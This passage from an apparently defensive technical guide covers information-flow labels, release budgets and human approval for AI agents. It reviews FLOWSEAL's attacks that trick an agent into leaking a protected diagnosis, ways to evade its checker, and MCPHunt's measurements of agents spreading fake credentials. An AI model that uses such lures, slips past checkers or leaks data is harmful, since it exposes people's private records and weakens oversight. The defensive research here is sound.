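The sample also needs fixes before anyone relies on it. If the membership lookup returned an empty list, nobody would be left in step 2 and the policy would allow the message. An incomplete list could omit someone who shouldn't see the message. The refusal at the end of the policy almost never applies, because the condition for asking a person is that the number of people left is zero or more, which is always true. A builder should refuse the call explicitly when the lookup fails. The sample expects the message's label to be a list of user IDs, so content labelled "public" needs its own case.

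### Counting the bits in a release

A builder can also limit how much each release reveals. If a model must choose its answer from k options fixed in advance, the answer reveals at most log₂ k bits on average. That is 1 bit for yes or no, 2 bits for four options, and about 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10. Free text has no comparably small limit.

FIDES records an answer's type beside its label. It ranks the types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers through fixed lists to free text, and joins them along with the labels. The join doesn't count answers, so two yes-or-no types join to give another yes-or-no type, although two answers can carry two bits. Costa and colleagues left restricted outputs out of their AgentDojo tests, so those results don't show how well restricted outputs work.

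Repeated releases add up, and n answers with k options each can reveal as much as n × log₂ k bits. A runtime therefore needs a separate running total, or release budget. Suppose a private file gives an employee's pay grade, which is equally likely to be any of 64 grades. Identifying the grade takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and the file's owner allows 3 bits to leave:

| Question | Cost in bits | Budget left | Grades still possible |
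|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 3 | 64 |
| Is the grade above 32? | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Which quarter of the remaining range is it in? | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Is it in the upper half of what remains? | 1 | Refused | 8 |

Without a budget, six yes-or-no questions would be enough to find the exact grade.

Each secret needs a single budget shared across all users and runs. Otherwise, two colleagues with 3 bits each could ask different questions and combine the answers to find the grade. The runtime must also fix the options before the model reads the file, because the choice of options could reveal something about its contents. If the model may decline to answer because of what the file contains, that counts as another option, and a yes-or-no question uses about 1.6 bits of the budget instead of 1. A refusal because the budget has run out reveals nothing about the grade, since it depends only on the earlier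 questions.

A limit on the average information revealed can still allow a single answer to reveal too much. "Is the grade 37?" reveals only about 0.12 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. But one time in 64 the answer is yes, which reveals the grade. A stricter rule would refuse any question if one of its answers would leave fewer than eight possible grades. It would refuse this question whatever the true grade is, so the refusal wouldn't reveal anything. Neither rule accounts for how much the revealed information matters.

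### FLOWSEAL

Agents mostly send free text, which is hard to budget. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FLOWSEAL, a system that uses a second language model to judge whether a message reveals protected records. The paper considers attackers who are outsiders talking to the agent. It leaves out prompt injection and assumes that the tools can be trusted.

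In their running example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants to find it out. Shim and colleagues devised three attacks:

- In the collaborative workspace lure, Emily shares a page of case notes and asks Jane to fill in her section.
- In semantic obfuscation, Emily lists true and false diagnoses and asks Jane to delete the wrong ones. The remaining entries disclose the diagnosis by omission.
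- In channel decoupling, Emily asks by email for a reply of just "completed", while a shared page asks for the details.

Existing defences often instruct the model to get consent before sharing private information. These attacks get around the instruction by making a request for information look like an ordinary task.

FLOWSEAL takes the decision to run a check away from that model:

1. Before the run, the data's owner registers each sensitive record with its text, its category and the people who may receive it. Software can also do this, using sources such as contacts and access lists.
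2. Code outside the model's context tracks which records the agent has read. A summary of two records needs permission for both.
3. An interceptor, also outside the model's context, stops every call that writes or shares something. It allows trusted recipients and blocks blacklisted ones.
4. For anyone else, it finds the tracked records that the recipient may not see and gives them to an isolated model, along with the proposed output. That model returns one word, SAFE or BLOCKED.

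The agent also gets instructions and tools for listing protected records and requesting the owner's consent. FLOWSEAL tracks every registered record from the start, so almost any message to an unknown recipient goes to the isolated model.

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the isolated model wrongly returns SAFE. This is a large exception, because that model makes nearly all the difficult decisions. The theorem shows that the agent can't skip the check, but not that the check is accurate. The theorem also covers only registered records. In one failed test, the agent disclosed an unregistered health detail, so the checker had nothing to compare it with.

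An owner's approval makes a recipient trusted for particular records, but the published algorithm allows a message to a trusted recipient before checking which records it involves. An implementation with a single list of trusted people would therefore treat consent to share one record as consent to share all of them.

### FLOWSEAL's results

The main tests used 105 scenarios from SPR, a simulation in which agents handle email, chat and shared documents. Each scenario ran three times, with DeepSeek-V3.2 running the agents and DeepSeek-R1 judging the leaks. The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked, compared with a prompt that tells the model to follow a strict consent procedure:

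| Attack | Consent procedure in the prompt | FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the owner to fake consent | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| A later SPR attack using emergencies and other excuses | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Collaborative workspace lure | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Semantic obfuscation | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Channel decoupling | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The paper's discussion gives 38.5% for the consent procedure under channel decoupling, but its results table gives 43.8%. FLOWSEAL leaked 0.5% on 378 scenarios adapted from the PrivacyLens benchmark and 3.3%, its worst result, on 571 from ConVerse. Changing the agent's model made little difference. Under the workspace lure, FLOWSEAL leaked 1.9% with GPT-4.1 mini and 0.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

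FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, which asked only for things like general advice that the agent could give without releasing anything sensitive. The best of the five prompt-based defences completed 75.9% of these tasks, but leaked 31.8% of items under the workspace lure.

FLOWSEAL did much worse when it should have released data. In a separate test, a language model played the data's owner and was told to consent if asked. FLOWSEAL disclosed only 32.7% of the records, while the four prompt-based defences tested disclosed 61.0% to 85.6%. Shim and colleagues attribute this to FLOWSEAL asking for consent less often. That is probably only part of the reason, because FLOWSEAL made 28% fewer requests than the prompt that did best on harmless tasks, but 48% fewer disclosures. For a builder who needs authorised sharing, this result matters more than the 72.4%.

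Removing parts of FLOWSEAL shows which ones do the work:

| Version | Items leaked under the workspace lure | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always returns BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always returns SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

When Shim and colleagues removed the agent's instructions, leaks rose from 0.5% to 8.8%, probably because a less careful agent sends the checker more sensitive text and the checker misses some of it. The low leak rate therefore depends partly on the agent's cooperation, although Shim and colleagues say the instructions aren't critical to security, since the interceptor works without them.

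In a small live test, Shim and colleagues ran the semantic obfuscation attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts and compared FLOWSEAL with PrivacyChecker, a defence that uses a language model to judge each flow of information. With PrivacyChecker, 34.7% of the items leaked, compared with none under FLOWSEAL. But PrivacyChecker only gives advice, which the agent can ignore. The test also counted a leak only when a sensitive fact appeared word for word in Notion, so it would have missed a paraphrase, or a diagnosis that Emily could work out from what the agent left on the page. The test does show that the interceptor can stop writes to real services without changing them.

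### Whether a model should have the final word

Bhattarai and Vu would not use language models in the gate at all. They argue that an attacker can always adapt text to get past a filter that judges text. FLOWSEAL reduces this risk because its checker never sees Emily's conversation with the agent. But the checker still reads the proposed output, which may include passages the agent copied from Emily's page. It also checks each output separately, so an attacker could split a fact across several harmless-looking messages, as Shim and colleagues acknowledge.

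*Agent libOS* lets a classifier veto a release or refer it to someone else, but not approve one. This is safer, but something else must then approve every message to a new recipient. When FLOWSEAL's checker blocked everything and the owners ignored requests for consent, the agent completed no tasks.

Shim and colleagues also claim that the language model enforces all of FIDES's policies, which would expose FIDES to their attacks. But Microsoft describes a deterministic policy engine, and in Costa and colleagues' published algorithm the planning loop, not the model, checks each call. Girrens and Wang also describe FIDES as blocking calls that violate a tool's policy. The model does decide which variables to open, but this changes the context label, not the check.

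Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, because it didn't fit their benchmarks. If Mark's diagnosis carried the reader set {Mark, Jane}, a policy that checks readers would stop the agent from writing it on Emily's page, however she framed the task. Semantic obfuscation would be harder to stop, because a deletion may contain no private text. The policy would have to check the label of the call as well as its arguments.

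### Asking a person to approve a release

A person who approves a message that would reach new readers is declassifying data. In an untrusted context, the person is also vouching for a call that a stranger may have prompted. Myers and colleagues call this vouching endorsement, and define a weaker property, qualified robustness, for systems that let untrusted data influence releases in a limited way.

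The person needs more than a tool name and an "Allow" button to make that decision. The prompt should show the exact message, who would gain access, where the private information came from, and any untrusted text that may have influenced the call. Microsoft suggests highlighting the origin of untrusted data, or what the agent would share and with whom. Its sample policy lists only user IDs, which are long strings of letters and digits, so a builder should replace them with names. For Alex, a useful prompt might be: "This reply uses Priya's sales preview, which Marco can't read. Marco's email asked for it."

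The runtime also has to send its request to the right person. Alex can read the preview, but that doesn't entitle him to share it. FLOWSEAL sends its requests to the data's owner, who would be Priya here. This is slower, because the release may have to wait until she replies.

There is little evidence on how well people make these decisions. Microsoft argues that routine approvals scale poorly and make people less vigilant, and Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue and social engineering, but neither measures how often people approve a harmful release. Invariant Labs' remark about "Always Allow" and the Prudentia experiments don't give that figure either. It is reasonable to expect people to read rare, specific prompts more carefully than constant ones, but these sources don't show how much more carefully.

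Repeated requests are a risk even with an attentive reviewer. If a person wrongly approves 5% of harmful releases and an attacker can trigger ten independent requests, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. FLOWSEAL's checker has a similar weakness, because the agent may reword a blocked message and submit it again. A runtime can limit the risk by counting refusals for each record and recipient and blocking further attempts after the first few.

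## Testing whether the labels can be relied on

Release rules, budgets and approval prompts depend on the effective label, so a wrong label undermines all three. A builder can test the labels by planting data whose correct label is known, running the agent, and checking which label the data has when it reaches a sink.

### The acceptance procedure

1. List every source, sink and store. Stores include caches, search indexes and saved conversation summaries, as well as the memory the agent writes to on purpose.
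2. Check that every path to a sink passes through the policy check. Use each sink by every available route, for example by posting a comment with the GitHub tool and then with a shell command. Compare the runtime's log with an independent record of network traffic and file changes. Anything that appears only in the independent record took an unmediated path.
3. Plant canaries in every source. A canary is a unique fake value, so finding it somewhere else proves that data flowed there. Write down the correct label for each one.
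4. Run ordinary tasks on test accounts, with no attacker involved.
5. Compare the effective label of each canary that reaches a sink or a store with the label on record.
6. Repeat the procedure after adding a tool or a memory store.

Step 2 is easier when all calls pass through one checkpoint. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a monitor that compares the agent's labels with the response's labels on every tool call. The comparison doesn't depend on what the labels mean. A separate "guard" for each data source assigns the labels. A tester can check the monitor with invented labels, then check each guard against real items.

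Step 6 matters because one new tool or memory store can add many paths between sources and sinks. Ten sources and six sinks make 60 pairs, and adding one tool that both reads and writes raises that to 77 (11 × 7). A new memory store adds an indirect route for every pair. The tester has to read stored items back in a fresh session, because the old session's context label would hide a missing label on the item.

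### Under-labelling and over-labelling

Two error rates summarise the comparison in step 5. A flow here means one piece of data reaching one sink call.

under-labelling rate = sensitive flows with too permissive a label ÷ all sensitive flows

over-labelling rate = harmless flows with too restrictive a label ÷ all harmless flows

A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between the under-labelling rate, which measures exposure to leaks, and the over-labelling rate, which measures lost work. If 950 of 1,000 flows are harmless, a runtime that labels every flow "public" is 95% accurate but protects none of the other 50.

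With reader sets, one label can be both too permissive and too restrictive. If the correct label is {Alex, Priya} and the runtime assigns {Alex, Marco}, Marco gains access he shouldn't have and Priya loses access she should have.

Over-labelling also has two causes that a tester should distinguish. It can come from a bug that makes a label stricter than the join of everything the model read, or from the conservative rule itself, which applies the full join even when the content needs a less strict label. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates part of the over-labelling that the rule causes. It studied calls to language models in code from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12% to 14% of the values that programs inserted into prompts did not reach the output. The join would still include the labels of those values.

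### What 300 clean flows establish

Suppose a test covers 300 sensitive flows and finds no under-labelling. If the flows are independent and the true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean flows, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean flows. At a 1% miss rate, an agent that handles 1,000 sensitive flows a week would under-label about ten of them.

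The flows in a test are rarely independent. If the 300 come from 30 tasks run ten times each, and all ten runs of a task succeed or fail together, the test has only 30 independent results, and the limit rises to about 9.5%. Xu and colleagues calculate their error rate per call site because, they note, methods tend to miss the flows of one call site together. Their tool, Sightline, uses a model's attention to estimate which inputs reached that model's output. It found all 476 flows in which a planted value reappeared word for word. The test covered four models with only 100 to 137 flows each, so the result shows only that each model's miss rate is below 3%.

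An attacker also chooses flows deliberately rather than at random. If 300 test flows are spread evenly over 60 pairs of sources and sinks, each pair gets five tests, and five clean results can't rule out a 45% miss rate on that pair. If all the misses come from one forgotten cache, an attacker who discovers the cache can use it every time.

Measured errors do cluster in this way. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues set GIF, which measures influence in bits, to miss 5% of true flows overall. All the misses fell in the fifth of cases where the model was most confident of its output, and GIF missed 27.4% of the true flows there. Sightline can be set to miss at most a chosen share of flows, such as 1%, but this limit holds only on average and only if new calls resemble the ones used to set it.

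A runtime applies fixed rules, so a path that drops a label once will probably drop it every time. A tester should therefore try every pair once before repeating any.

### MCPHunt

*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used canaries to measure how often agents carry credentials across boundaries when nobody is attacking them. The agent had eight MCP servers: files, Git, a knowledge graph, a database, web requests, time, a shell and a browser. The canaries imitated real credentials, such as payment and cloud service keys, and were in configuration files, database tables and web pages. Five models worked through 147 tasks, such as copying a project or writing a status report, in a total of 3,615 runs.

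Some tasks can't be done without moving the secret. An agent told to "copy everything" has to copy the keys too. Li and colleagues separated these from tasks such as summaries and scripts, where the agent could have left the credentials out, and called propagation in the latter group policy-violating:

| Model | Runs in which a canary spread | Policy-violating rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
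| GPT-5.2 | 20.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.4% | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.8% | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.2% | 41.3% | 92.2% |

Whether canaries spread depended more on the route the data took than on the model. With GPT-5.4, they spread in 29 of 39 runs that moved data from the browser to local storage, and in none of the 39 runs where the agent came across secrets while doing another task. Li and colleagues suggest that web pages are harder because they mix credentials with other content, whereas a database query can leave out the column of keys.

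The controls vary in strength. In 81 runs of tasks worded to avoid sensitive values, no canary spread. When GPT-5.4 repeated 108 tasks with a different set of fake credentials, the rate was 20.4% instead of 25.9%, a difference that could be chance. A third control, with test-format credentials, has a rate of 0% for every model only because the scoring software sets it to zero, so it is not evidence that the detector avoids false alarms.

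The policy-violating rates are best read as upper limits. In one task, the agent is told to keep a database "in sync" with a staff directory. The benchmark counts copying the staff members' keys as a violation, although some people would think the request required it. The tasks are also synthetic, and the servers don't include email or cloud storage.

MCPHunt measures whether data moves but doesn't check whether a runtime labels it correctly. A builder can reuse the method to test labels by recording the effective label each time a canary reaches a sink. Tasks that require copying are the most useful for this. They spread a canary in 81% of GPT-5.4's runs, so collecting 300 runs in which a canary spreads would take about 370 attempts, compared with about 2,200 for tasks where copying was optional.

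For the same reason, the agent shouldn't receive special privacy instructions during a label test. Detailed instructions cut GPT-5.4's policy-violating rate from 13.9% to 0.3%, leaving almost no violating flows on which to check the labels.

Li and colleagues also tried a guard that stops tainted values at the point of writing. Across 387 pairs of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, canaries reached a sink in 40.1% of runs without the guard and 4.7% with it. The two sets of runs used different code and mostly different prompts, so the size of the drop is unreliable. All 18 remaining leaks were on the route from browser to local storage, where canaries also arrived through the web request tool. The guard did not register that tool as a source, but a complete list in step 1 would have included it.

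### What exact matching can and can't find

MCPHunt searches for a whole canary or a distinctive piece of at least ten characters. A long random string won't appear by chance, so a match is reliable evidence of a verbatim copy, and anyone can check it. The method misses canaries that the agent encodes, paraphrases or summarises.

Li and colleagues looked for disclosures the detector had missed in 150 runs that it had passed as clean, out of 698 in which the agent had read sensitive data. A language model acting as judge flagged 12 of the 150, or 8%. None contained a whole canary. Four contained fragments, and eight named a type of secret or where it was kept without giving its value. The result suggests that exact matching misses some disclosures, but the 8% is not a reliable miss rate because the study used a single judge and a broad definition of disclosure.

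A tester can sometimes check a label without finding the data it describes. Suppose a run starts in a public context and then includes one private file. Under the conservative join, everything the model writes afterwards should be labelled private. The tester can ask for a summary, a translation and a yes-or-no answer, and check that each is labelled private. If the runtime drops the labels of inputs it classifies as irrelevant, the tester needs examples with known answers, such as those in Cai and colleagues' TaintBench.

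The canaries shouldn't all look like credentials. GitHub's MCP server scans some tool calls for secrets, so a test can pass with a wrong label because the scanner stopped a fake key. GitHub (2025) warns that this feature won't stop leaks of other kinds of data, or leaks through channels it doesn't scan. An invented salary or client name tests the label without setting off the scanner.

### Reading the log of a dry run

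In a dry run, the runtime propagates labels and logs policy violations but blocks nothing. Microsoft Agent Framework does this when `enable_policy_enforcement=False`. Microsoft recommends a dry run when adding labels to an existing agent, so that developers can see in the log what the policy would have blocked and turn on enforcement once the false-positive rate is acceptable.

That procedure finds over-labelling, which produces violations. Under-labelled data passes the check, so finding it requires a log that also includes allowed calls and their labels. Microsoft's documentation is unclear on whether its audit log includes allowed calls. One passage describes the log as covering blocked calls and calls sent for approval, and another describes it as covering every call.

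With canaries in place, a tester can read the log for both errors. In this invented example, the agent makes 500 calls to public sinks:

| Contents of the call | Policy would block | Policy would allow |
|---|---|---|
| A private canary (100 calls) | 97, correctly | 3, under-labelled |
| Only public data (400 calls) | 60, over-labelled | 340, correctly |

The under-labelling rate is 3% and the over-labelling rate is 15%. Someone who read only the violations would find 60 false alarms among the 157 entries (38%) and would miss the three leaks.

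For each of the three leaks, the tester should work backwards to the last point where the label was right. *SafeFlow* describes a typical miss in its own system as a read and a later send that each look plausible, with nothing connecting them. Its typical false alarm is a send that the system holds back because a record of authorisation is missing. The remedy is to supply the record, not to lower the label. The tester should also read a blocked call before dismissing it as a false alarm, because a call without a canary may still contain a paraphrase.

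Measuring how many tasks enforcement would cause to fail requires a live test, because in a dry run the agent carries on as if the call were allowed. After a real block, it might find another way to finish, ask the user or give up. In a live test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Li and colleagues' guard blocked 49 writes, and the agent completed 79.5% of tasks, compared with 76.9% without the guard. The sample was too small to establish whether the guard changed the completion rate.

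A dry run also doesn't block any calls. On live accounts, the three under-labelled calls and the 97 correctly flagged ones would all have gone out, so the planted data has to be fake and the destinations should be test accounts wherever possible.

### Testing a server's own labels

A server's declaration needs a test on the running server. Studies that read only source code or registry entries can't observe how a deployed server enforces access or how someone has configured it, as *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out. For a server that labels its results, a tester can do the following:

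- Request a known public item, a known private item, and a search result that contains both. The mixed result should be labelled private, which GitHub's first label for issue searches got wrong.
- Change the public item to private and request it again. If the label is still "public", the server is probably using an outdated copy of the access settings.
- Make the server's visibility lookup fail. If the result arrives without a label, the runtime should apply its default.
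- Send a canary as an argument to a tool that claims to stay within a closed environment, and watch the network and the file system.

The monitored runs that IBM Research uses to infer annotations could supply the observations for the last of these checks. The check might catch a tool like the example in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, which is described as a weather lookup but also saves the city to the user's history and reports the query to an analytics service. The paper found mismatches in 9.93% of 19,200 pairs of descriptions and code. Most concerned what the tool could do, with overclaiming especially common, so the share with an undeclared leak is smaller. That share is also less certain because a language model made the judgements.

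A tester can watch the traffic of a server that runs locally, but sees only the responses from a remote one. The tester can send a canary to the remote server from one account and search for it from another, but failing to find it is weak evidence, because the operator may have copied it somewhere the tester can't look.

Results also go out of date, for example when a server loads its main code from an outside site each time it runs, as *MCP-38* describes. A builder who relies on a server's labels should repeat these requests regularly with new canaries. Many servers, including most in Afsar's random sample, have no declarations, so the requests test the runtime's default instead.

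### Signs of a failing system

Some faults show up in ordinary logs between tests:

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A label falls after a tool call, with no release on record | The tool's declaration replaced the inferred label | Compare the stored inferred, asserted and effective labels |
| Data read from memory has no label | The store dropped it, or something wrote to the store without the runtime | Save a labelled canary and read it back in a new session |
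| People approve almost every request | The system over-labels, or people have stopped reading the prompts | Review a sample of approvals and add test requests |
| Network traffic has no matching log entry | A path bypasses the policy check | Repeat step 2 for that tool |
| Almost every run ends with a private context | A default or one source is too strict | Find out which source raised the label |

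A high approval rate is hard to interpret. If people approve 198 of 200 requests, the policy may be blocking harmless work, or they may be approving leaks without reading the requests. Microsoft's framework makes careless approval more likely because its approval prompt shows only the tool's name and the label that caused the block. A tester can tell the two apart by adding a few requests that contain fake data and that a careful reader would refuse. If people approve these as readily as the real ones, asking for approval provides no protection.
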